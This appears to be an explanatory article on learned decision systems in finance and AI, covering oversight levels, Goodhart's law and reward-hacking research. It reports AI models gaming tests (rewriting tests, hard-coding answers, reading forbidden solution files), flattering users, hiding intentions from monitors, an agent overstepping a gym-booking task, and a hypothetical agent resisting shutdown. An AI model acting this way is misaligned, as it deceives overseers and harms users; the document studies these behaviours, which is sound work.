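# Learned machine decisions in finance, work, infrastructure and weapons, and whether they stay subordinate to human goals

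## How machines came to make decisions, and what it means for them to stay subordinate

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to make decisions that people would otherwise make, such as whether to sell a share, what interest to charge on a loan, who works the Saturday shift, or how much power a station should feed into the grid. A *decision system* is software whose output people or other machines carry out, or normally follow, as a decision. It need not be fully automatic. A program that only scores loan applicants is a decision system if the loan officer follows its score nearly every time.

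Some decision systems run entirely on rules that a person wrote. Others are *learned systems*, whose behaviour comes at least partly from data or from trial and error. An engineer can check written rules line by line, but a learned system's behaviour often depends on millions or billions of numbers set by a training procedure. People hand decisions to both kinds of system for speed, cost and consistency. They expect the machine to stay *subordinate*, which means that it pursues the goal they gave it, as they meant it, and accepts correction. *Correction* here means a person changing the system's goal, reversing its action or switching it off.

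Machines made simple decisions long before computers existed. In 1788 James Watt fitted his steam engines with a spinning governor, which throttled the steam as the engine sped up. Programmers put similar rules into software in the 1950s, and by 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that improved its own play at checkers (draughts). *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, traces the most recent steps, which came quickly. Around 2020 generative AI produced content on request, from late 2024 developers explicitly trained it to reason through requests, and now it can chain together sequences of actions by itself. Financial firms are likewise moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, according to *The Mills Review*, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in July 2026.

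### The decision loop

Whatever method a machine uses, its work has five steps. It observes, which means that sensors or databases supply measurements of the present situation. From these it predicts something that nobody can measure yet, such as what will happen next. It chooses an action, then acts by sending an order, a message or a signal to a motor. Finally it records the result, and the record feeds the next round. (The simplest machines skip the prediction.)

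A decision loop can run without malfunctioning and still go wrong because of what its records leave out. For example, a supermarket's ordering system might count 40 cartons of milk at closing time and forecast demand of 110 for the next day. It orders 80, which leaves a margin of ten. If customers buy 95 cartons, the system logs 95 sold and 25 left over. But if 150 customers each want a carton, it logs 120 sold and doesn't record the 30 people who left without one. A forecast fitted to such logs would repeatedly be too low.

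A system's *objective* is the quantity its builders design or train it to maximize or minimize. In the milk example, the quantity to minimize might be wasted cartons plus lost sales. Its *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that maps a situation to an action. For the milk, the rule is to order the forecast plus ten, minus the stock. The objective is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want, and a system can improve the proxy while making the outcome people want worse.

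### Four ways of choosing

A household thermostat chooses by **written rules**. It switches the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and changes nothing in between. Anyone who reads the rules can predict what the machine will do. But the rules can fail in situations their author did not foresee. If someone leaves a window open in January, the boiler runs all day, as the rules require.

An email filter chooses by **prediction from past data**. Engineers fit a model to a large number of messages that people have already marked as junk or genuine, and for each new message the model returns a probability *p* that it is junk. To turn that probability into a decision, somebody has to say how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that delivering a junk message causes 1 unit of annoyance and losing a genuine one causes 99. The expected annoyance is then *p* from delivering a message and 99(1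 − *p*) from blocking it, so the filter should block only when *p* > 99(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.99. An office that minded both mistakes equally would keep the same model and block above 0.5. Because the threshold depends on a human judgement about how bad each mistake is, a complaint about a biased or reckless "algorithm" may concern the threshold rather than the model.

A video app can choose the next clip by **reinforcement learning**, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Engineers give the system a reward, such as minutes watched, rather than examples of the right clip, and it shifts towards choices that bring more reward. It tries to maximise the total *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a sensational clip that brings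 10 minutes today but puts the viewer off tomorrow scores 10, while a milder clip that brings 6 minutes on each day scores higher, at 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4. Because it can accept a loss now for a gain later, reinforcement learning suits tasks such as running a plant or working through a large share order. The same trade-off makes supervision harder, since an action that looks wrong by itself may belong to a sequence that brings more reward overall. The system also has to try bad actions, in a simulator or in the world, before the data can show that they are bad.

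A **language-model agent** is a large language model (a program that learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) that is given tools and a task, and plans and acts over many steps. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* uses holiday planning to distinguish an assistant, which suggests flights, from an agent, which finds them, draws up the itinerary and makes the reservations. The newspaper also describes a study of Perplexity's Comet browser that made the same distinction. The study excluded plain searches and question-and-answer exchanges, and used the word "agentic" only where the software operated the browser itself or did something in another program. The policy of such an agent is hard to locate, because part of it lies in the model's training and part in the user's instruction, and the web pages the agent reads can change what it does next.

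Real systems combine these methods. An agent may call a prediction model, and a written rule may restrict both. Such a rule is a *hard limit* when it is outside the learned system, so that the system cannot override it to get a better score. For example, a mail server has a hard limit if it never deletes messages from the user's own contacts, whatever the value of *p*.

### How much authority a machine holds

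How a machine chooses is a poor guide to how much it is allowed to do. The thermostat has the crudest policy of the four and acts entirely alone, while a very capable agent might draft letters that a person reads and sends. A machine's authority depends on whether people can refuse its choice before it acts or can only review the record afterward.

Figures on how much authority firms grant AI agents come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which the Bank published on 26 October 2026. The survey drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions on AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the answers, which fit four levels of authority.

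| Level of authority | What the agent does | Share of full-survey respondents with such agents |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Supports a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Act within set limits | Executes actions that fit predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone under stated conditions | Acts, but needs a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | Initiates and executes actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

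The shares add up to 150% because one firm can run several agents at different levels. They count firms, so they don't measure how many decisions machines make. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. The middle levels can also mislead, since an agent that works inside predefined rules may need no approval for anything it does, while one with "conditional autonomy" must sometimes stop and get approval. At each successive level, people leave a wider range of situations to the agent.

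Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the regulators' results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The share of respondents using AI of any kind rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but this trend also needs caution because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those with high materiality. If one of those ten gave its agents more authority, the survey percentages would hardly change, but the effect on the financial system could be large.

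The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. Those are shares of uses, while the 2026 figures are shares of firms, so the 2% in both years is not evidence that the level of autonomy did not change.

The kind of task matters as much as the level. Most of the agents in the 2026 survey help with office productivity and coding. DIGIT reported that no more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The question covered only AI agents, so the figure leaves out conventional trading software, which has sent orders without anyone's approval for decades. The survey also found a weakness at the record step of the loop. Although 94% of full-survey respondents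 had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

Outside British finance, managers describe less human oversight. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, which asked 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million about five types of AI. For each type, between 54% and 59% said that their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes without human approval. These figures combine levels of autonomy that the British regulators counted separately, so they should be compared with the regulators' 46% as much as with their 2%. They also reflect what managers believe about their own teams. Of those whose companies had adopted AI quickly, 25% reported some loss of visibility,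 control or agent permissions.

A coarser scale is common in financial regulation. The economist Jon Danielsson's *AI and financial stability* (2025) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who makes every decision with the machine's help, from a human *on* the loop, who supervises and can intervene, and a human *out of* the loop. It describes finance as largely in the loop and moving towards on the loop. Breeden expects that movement to continue. In remarks quoted in CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, she said that relying on a person to check everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic". If she is right, people will increasingly have to rely on machines staying subordinate without anyone watching each step.

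### What "subordinate" can mean

"Subordinate" can mean that a system does what its user told it to do, that it does what the user meant, or that it accepts correction. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

According to The Indian Express, an Australian man asked an agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, booked classes weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list. This satisfied the wording of the task, but he had not authorised these actions, and presumably it had not occurred to him that he needed to forbid them.

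Accepting correction is a separate property from following instructions and from doing what people meant. A system may misread its owner badly and still stop as soon as the owner says so, which limits the damage to what it did before anyone noticed. Another may serve its owner's wishes very well and yet act to prevent a shutdown, since it cannot finish its task once it is off. Each property needs a different check. Engineers can compare behaviour with a written instruction. Only the people concerned can judge, often after the fact, whether the behaviour is what they meant. A test of whether a system accepts correction has to include an attempt to correct it.

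People have always delegated decisions, and have always run the risk that the agent's aims differ from the principal's. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, made this point in a November 2026 speech summarised by Legal 500, in which he said that AI agents may mark a "new age of delegation". A fund manager on an annual bonus is a familiar example of the risk. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because a human agent can lose a job or face a court, and knows a great deal, without being told, about what a client would never want. With software, somebody has to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it held. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) lists these among the questions that financial institutions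 still need to settle.

Even if each system obeys its owner, many such systems acting together may not serve anyone's goal. Suppose that a bank has 1,000 equal depositors and keeps enough cash to repay 100 of them at once. Each depositor has an agent with instructions to move the money elsewhere if more than 5% of deposits leave in a day. One day, 51 people happen to withdraw their savings for house purchases and holidays. The other 949 depositors' agents act within seconds, and the bank runs out of cash. Every agent did what its owner said, and arguably what its owner meant, and would have stopped on request, but hardly any of the owners wanted the bank to fail.

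This is *herding*, in which many decision makers take the same action because they respond alike to the same signal or to one another. The Financial Policy Committee warned of something similar in November 2026, when it said that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond. Business Quarter reported that the harm could arise even where each system operates as its owners intended. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that Breeden had raised a similar worry about trading agents in June, and had added that the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted away from the original ones. The remedies she mentioned work on the market as a whole, which an owner cannot do by correcting one agent. They were a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts a whole market or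 process when a measurement crosses a threshold, or a *kill switch*, a control that stops one system, or one class of systems, at once.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

People have argued about whether machines can depart from their makers' purposes for nearly as long as machine learning has existed. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in the journal *Science*. One of his examples was Samuel's checkers program, which could play better than Samuel after some hours of practice. Wiener took this as proof that a machine can exceed the limitations of its designer.

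Wiener warned that a learning machine could be dangerous without rebelling, because it works much faster than a person. Its operators may lack the information to step in until the action is complete, and some actions cannot be undone. He argued that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they give the machine at the start is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He compared the danger to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water as ordered and keeps fetching it while the house floods. His serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war as a game and wins on points at the cost of everything its owners care about. He also doubted that anyone could have a servant both completely intelligent and completely subservient.

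Samuel answered in *Science* that September and called his reply a refutation. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a computer seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that the computer derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. On this view, learning changes nothing essential, because the learning procedure is itself a set of instructions, and people remain responsible for bad outcomes.

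Wiener's argument assumes that people state their purposes imperfectly, that the machine acts faster than they can supervise it, and that some of its actions are irreversible. If any of these is false, the argument is much weaker. For example, a slow machine with the wrong purpose may do little harm if a person can reverse everything it does. Samuel's argument assumes instead that whatever follows from a programmer's instructions counts as something the programmer put in. That is true in a strict sense, but instructions can have consequences that nobody intended or foresaw. Samuel did not write the numerical weights his program came to use to judge board positions, and he could not have listed its moves beforehand.

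The two positions are largely compatible. The gym agent needed no will of its own. Samuel could have said, correctly, that its conduct followed from its training and instructions, and Wiener could have replied that this was his complaint. They disagree about how reassuring it is that a machine's goals come from humans, and Wiener has the stronger case, at least for fast systems whose actions are hard to reverse.

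Samuel also describes a single programmer, whose intentions the machine carries out. Today the maker and the user are often different companies, so the user may not know what the maker put into the system. In the 2026 British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, according to DIGIT. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI in the 2024 survey had only a "partial understanding" of it.

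Samuel's one reservation was that machines of the "neural net" type, which every language-model agent now runs on, might be unpredictable and therefore potentially dangerous, because nobody would know their internal connections. He left the matter until such machines became practical, since the largest nets anyone could then build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain.

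## Giving a machine its goal and checking it before use

Wiener's warning was about the moment when people give a machine its purpose. In practice, the people responsible state the purpose in words, choose a quantity the machine can measure, add penalties and hard limits, and choose the data from which the system learns. They then test the system on past cases, run it alongside the existing process without letting it act, and release it in stages. A mistake in an early step can pass every later test, because the tests often measure the same quantity the system was trained to maximise.

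### Writing the objective

A hypothetical help desk exists to solve callers' problems. Its managers can compare results with that purpose later, but a training procedure needs a way to measure which of two calls went better. So they score the learned system that decides how to handle each call by the number of calls it closes per hour. When the system works through problems properly, it closes 6 calls an hour and solves all of them. When it brushes callers off, it closes 15 but solves only 3. Training on this score therefore favours brushing callers off, even though that halves the number of problems solved.

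The managers could have found this fault before training anything by asking what the highest-scoring behaviour would look like. This takes little effort, but it reveals only the tricks that someone involved thinks of.

Suppose they now subtract one point for each caller who rings back. If all 12 callers whose problems weren't solved ring back, brushing callers off scores 15 − 12 = 3 and proper work scores 6, so the ranking is right again.

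| Policy | Calls closed per hour | Problems solved | Score if every unsolved caller rings back | Score if none can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Brush the caller off | 15 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

But call-backs are a proxy too. If only a share *q* of the unsolved callers ring back, brushing callers off scores 15 − 12*q* points an hour, which is more than 6 whenever *q* is below 0.75. A system that learns to recognise callers who cannot ring back, such as people on borrowed phones, can brush them off for 15 points an hour while treating everyone else well. A larger penalty per call-back would not prevent this, because these callers never ring back.

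A hard limit could instead prevent the phone system from ending a call until the caller confirms that the problem is solved or an employee takes over. The system could still meet this limit in an unwanted way, for instance by wearing callers down until they confirm. A lender that maximises profit per loan, or a factory that minimises the wage bill per shift, has to make the same choices.

### Why strong optimisation widens the gap

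The help desk is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had described a year earlier. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measurement. Suppose that true quality and measurement error vary equally, each along a bell curve, across the policies a company might choose. A policy that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be only 1 point better than average, and one that scores 10 above only 5 better. Choosing high scores still helps, but the overestimate grows with the score. Extremal Goodhart occurs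 when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal fails. Among human staff who close between 4 and 8 calls an hour, the quicker ones may well be more skilled, but we can't infer from this that a machine that closes 15 is more skilled still.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. Easy problems lead to short calls and satisfied callers, so cutting a call short doesn't make the caller more satisfied. In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits the proxy, such as a contractor who splits each call into two tickets because the desk pays by the ticket.

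The distribution of errors in the score determines whether the true result merely lags behind the score or gets worse. In the mathematical model of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), bell-curve errors produce only a very weak effect. But if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true successes, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses "strong" only for cases where the goal falls to its minimum as the score approaches its maximum. A team that has seen only ordinary scores may be unable to tell which case it is in.

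*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy reward can end up lowering the true reward. It treats the achievable policies as a region with a border. Training moves through the region in the direction that raises the proxy, and at first the true reward can rise too. At the border, training has to change direction, and if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is too wide, it turns towards policies with a lower true reward.

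Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed the resulting curve in 2023 with models of human preference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that the proxy score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. The "true" score came from another fixed model standing in for human judges, so the experiment is better evidence for the curve's shape than for where a deployed system would peak.

### Paying for one task among several

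Economists had met a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why firms so often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot, and the worker's cost depends only on the total effort. If *t*₁ is effort on the measured task and *t*₂ is effort on the other, expected pay is β + α*t*₁, where β is the fixed wage and α is the reward per unit of measured effort.

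If α is above zero, each unit of effort that the worker moves from *t*₂ to *t*₁ raises expected pay by α without increasing total effort, so *t*₂ falls to zero. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and can divide the effort as the employer asks. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do better with a flat wage. The paper gives the example of the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A footnote describes a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

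The flat wage does not work for machines, because a reward that never varies gives a training procedure nothing to learn from, whereas people on a salary still do some work. Their other advice applies better. Constraints can replace incentives where performance is hard to measure, which is an argument for hard limits. They also found that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. At the help desk, the machine could take password resets, where a successful login shows that the problem is solved, and people could take everything else.

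### Choosing the training data

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system given a correct written goal learns a different one that earned the same reward in training, and pursues it competently in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from *specification gaming*, in which the system exploits a flaw in the written goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In one, an agent learned a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Rogero (2026) describes a medical example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Models trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays had learned to identify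 scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as gaming, but if the diagnoses in the training data were right, it is closer to misgeneralisation.

When the written goal is wrong, the score can stay high while the purpose suffers, so monitoring the score won't expose the fault, and the remedy is to rewrite the objective. When the system has learned the wrong goal from a correct objective, the score falls after conditions change, and the remedy is more varied training data. Greater ability may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with a biased idea of reward can pursue the wrong goal more effectively as its predictions improve.

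A system can also learn to cheat from its training data. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a file that tested the answer, and let them edit both. A stronger model supplied 16,000 worked solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed the test, as is common practice. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test so that it always returned "true".

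Two models cheated on more than 96% of puzzles after training on this set and then with reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and retrained one of the models, its cheating stayed near zero. Clean examples don't guarantee that a model won't cheat, though, because two other models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

### Testing before and during release

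Tests on past data are safe, take few resources, and expose systems that predict badly. But they cannot show the results of actions that nobody took. If human staff rarely dismissed callers, the help desk's logs contain little about what callers do after being dismissed.

A test also loses value if the system can see it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to the core of an operating system. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, and more search did not reliably close it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line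 "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The researchers count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad because ordinary bugs also cause a gap, as Khalifa and colleagues note. The gap still measures how much visible tests can overstate a system's performance.

In shadow mode, a system receives live cases and records what it would have done, while staff continue to make the decisions. This exposes broken data feeds and cases where the system and staff disagree. But the system's decisions don't affect callers, so the test can't show whether callers would ring back, complain or learn to exploit it.

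A staged release gathers those reactions from a small group of users first. It can miss harms that are slow or rare, and it may be too small to show herding. Some language models also show signs of distinguishing tests from real use, which makes any trial harder to interpret.

A trial can also fail because it measures the same proxy as training. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users so much that the company withdrew the update. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later wrote that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and so had its A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of real users. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers found the model slightly "off",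 but the company launched it because of the favourable A/B results. People who reward flattery in training are likely to approve of it in a trial as well. In the account that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI also suspected that several changes had caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial alone.

### How often language models cheat

Measured rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) took 89 computing tasks and planted a folder with the solution and the tests in each agent's workspace. Monitoring software logged every access to those files, so the method needs no judge. The researchers then varied one instruction. A general warning mentioned a possible vulnerability and asked the agent to avoid it, while an exact ban named the folder and forbade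 reading it.

| Agent's model | No warning | General warning | Exact ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is the most realistic, since designers seldom know in advance which shortcut a system will find. Some agents counted in the no-warning figures may have seen nothing wrong with reading the files. Claude Opus 5, for example, openly reported in one task that it had read them. All the rates are lower bounds, because the software detected only the planted shortcuts. Even an exact ban left room for interpretation, as when GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that the ban covered reading the files but perhaps not running them.

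Unclear tasks may account for some cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents hard-coded the test answers in 0% to 2.1% of 145 clear problems and in 22% to 44% of only nine ambiguous ones.

Instructions not to cheat had little effect in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The table that Rogero reproduces from it shows cheating in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% after "Please do not cheat" and 95% after a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. To find cheating by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks, METR first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the affected tasks. The second search found far more cheating, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores.

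*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of them outside coding. In one, which resembles the help desk, a customer-service bot had to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer could rate it. The researchers measured whether the bot withheld the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings.

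They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later versions gamed their tasks 32% to 170% more often. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress to cheat. Overall, evidence on whether more capable models game tasks more is mixed, and Zhao and colleagues found smaller shortfalls in stronger models.

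### Whether the habit spreads

Cheating in one task can carry over to others. After learning to cheat on arithmetic puzzles, two of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained also cheated on a standard coding test. Among solutions that passed the visible checks, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% in one model and from 4% to 41% in the other. Their technique also changed from rewriting the test to hard-coding its answers, which suggests the models had learned something more general than a single trick. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

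The evidence that learning to cheat leads to more serious misconduct is less consistent. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end. It also behaved worse on unrelated tests, including one in which a trading assistant could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. In runs where the model never learned to cheat, its behavior on these tests did not get worse. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, reported that models that had learned reward hacking scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, although they were more deceptive on further tests.

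Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without further training. Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all on programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. In the main model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams also told that passing code would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that later saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

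When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so it looks more like an effect of context than a lasting habit. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

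### Remedies and their limits

Using several measures makes it harder to raise the score without serving the purpose. The help desk could, for example, phone a random sample of callers a week later, including those who never called back. But if the results of these calls are part of the reward, they become a target too, so it helps to keep at least one measure out of training and use it only for audit.

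Limiting how far a system optimises its score reduces the pressure to game it. If the help desk's original score stops rising at 6 calls an hour, brushing callers off scores the same as helping them properly. The cap therefore removes the incentive to brush callers off, but it doesn't add one to help them. Designers can instead stop training before the true result starts to fall, but they need an independent measure of that result to know when to stop.

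Another approach is to treat the objective as uncertain. When a measurement is merely noisy, *Embedded Agency* suggests Bayesian reasoning, which discounts a measured advantage according to how reliable it is. Suppose the average policy solves 5 problems an hour, policy A scored 8 in a brief trial and policy B scored 7 in a long one. If 40% of A's advantage is likely to be real and 90% of B's, the best estimates are 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.2 for A and 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 for B, so B is the better choice. A system could also hold several candidate objectives and ask a person when they recommend different actions, though this would slow it down. Neither method accounts for an error that nobody included in the model, such as the callers who cannot ring back.

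Human judgements can convey aims that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare or rate outputs, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the model rates highly. But the predicted rating is another proxy for what people want. A survey by Casper and colleagues, summarised in *The Veto Variable*, lists sparse feedback and inconsistent, non-expert judges among the method's fundamental limits. The GPT-4o update showed that users may also sincerely prefer something that serves them badly.

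Developers can also penalize cheating when they detect it. Khalifa and colleagues found that such penalties brought cheating below 20% while the model's honest performance kept improving, but this requires a reliable detector. Rogero warns that if developers use a model's written reasoning to detect cheating and build that monitoring into the reward, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

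*Inoculation prompting* means telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable in that setting. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved in other ways only about as much as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that another team found no measurable benefit. When Jose and Stastny tried to teach the model the same message beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents, the wider misbehaviour got worse.

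Teaching a model rules in advance has also had limited success. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one coding test, and the versions that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat. Rewarding them for following the constitution during the coding training did not reduce their cheating. These versions cheated less than the original on short written tasks that did not resemble the coding ones, but automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating in code.

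## Trading shares

Share trading involves three decisions, and profit is a useful score for only some of them. It looks like an easy objective to define because a computer can measure it in dollars every second. The first decision is what to hold. The second is how to carry out the order, which can take hours if it is large. The third is what prices to quote, and it falls to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to trade with anyone and sells at a slightly higher price than it buys.

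Written rules can handle all three. An index fund holds every company in an index in proportion to its market value. A simple execution program sells the same number of shares every five minutes. A market maker's program lowers both its prices when it holds too many shares, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers.

Learned systems have mostly supplied predictions to such programs. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave while on the Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) cited a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was common among these firms, but mostly in simple forms that weigh a few inputs, such as recent price swings. Hall understood that firms used neural networks to look for trading signals, then built those signals into more predictable programs. Two years later, Breeden reported that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly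 for lower-risk work such as research.

### Language models that choose what to hold

There is little good evidence that language models pick investments well. Much of what exists comes from backtests, which run a strategy on past prices. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that fully dealt with trading costs or with the chance that the model's training data included the outcomes. A model trained on text from 2024 may have learned which shares rose in 2023, and showing it only the news from before each simulated trade does not remove that information.

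Researchers can also let the test results shape the strategy. FinMem, one of the systems in the review, has a setting for how much risk it takes, and its developers chose the value that earned the most during the test period. When another team reran a system called TradingAgents on five shares over a year, costs cut its Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of that return) from 0.43 to 0.22. Xu and colleagues picked their 18 studies by hand and graded only what the papers reported, so the profits may be real even though the papers don't establish that they are.

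Live tests avoid the memory problem, because no training data contains future prices, but they take a long time to separate skill from luck. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents built on 21 models for 50 trading days. Over that period, even for a good strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the typical random swing in the result is more than twice the expected gain.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), written by the company that ran the agents, provides a much larger record of live trading, in cryptocurrency. It covers two groups of agents that users had configured with sliders and written instructions. In the first group, 3,505 agents traded real money in 12 joke currencies for 21 days. Only 16.2% finished in profit, though a 2.3% fee on each trade made that hard.

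The second group traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire, mostly with pretend money at live prices. In one week of August 2026, 15% of the active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of retail accounts. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well ordinary traders do. Even without fees, the agents would have lost $148,000 by late July.

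The choice of model mattered less than the software around it. When Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 situations, they found no measurable difference in the quality of the decisions. *When Agents Trade* (2025) likewise found, in live tests on shares and cryptocurrencies, that the agent's design affected results more than the model did. Even some almost trivial design details had an effect. Barton and colleagues' agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list.

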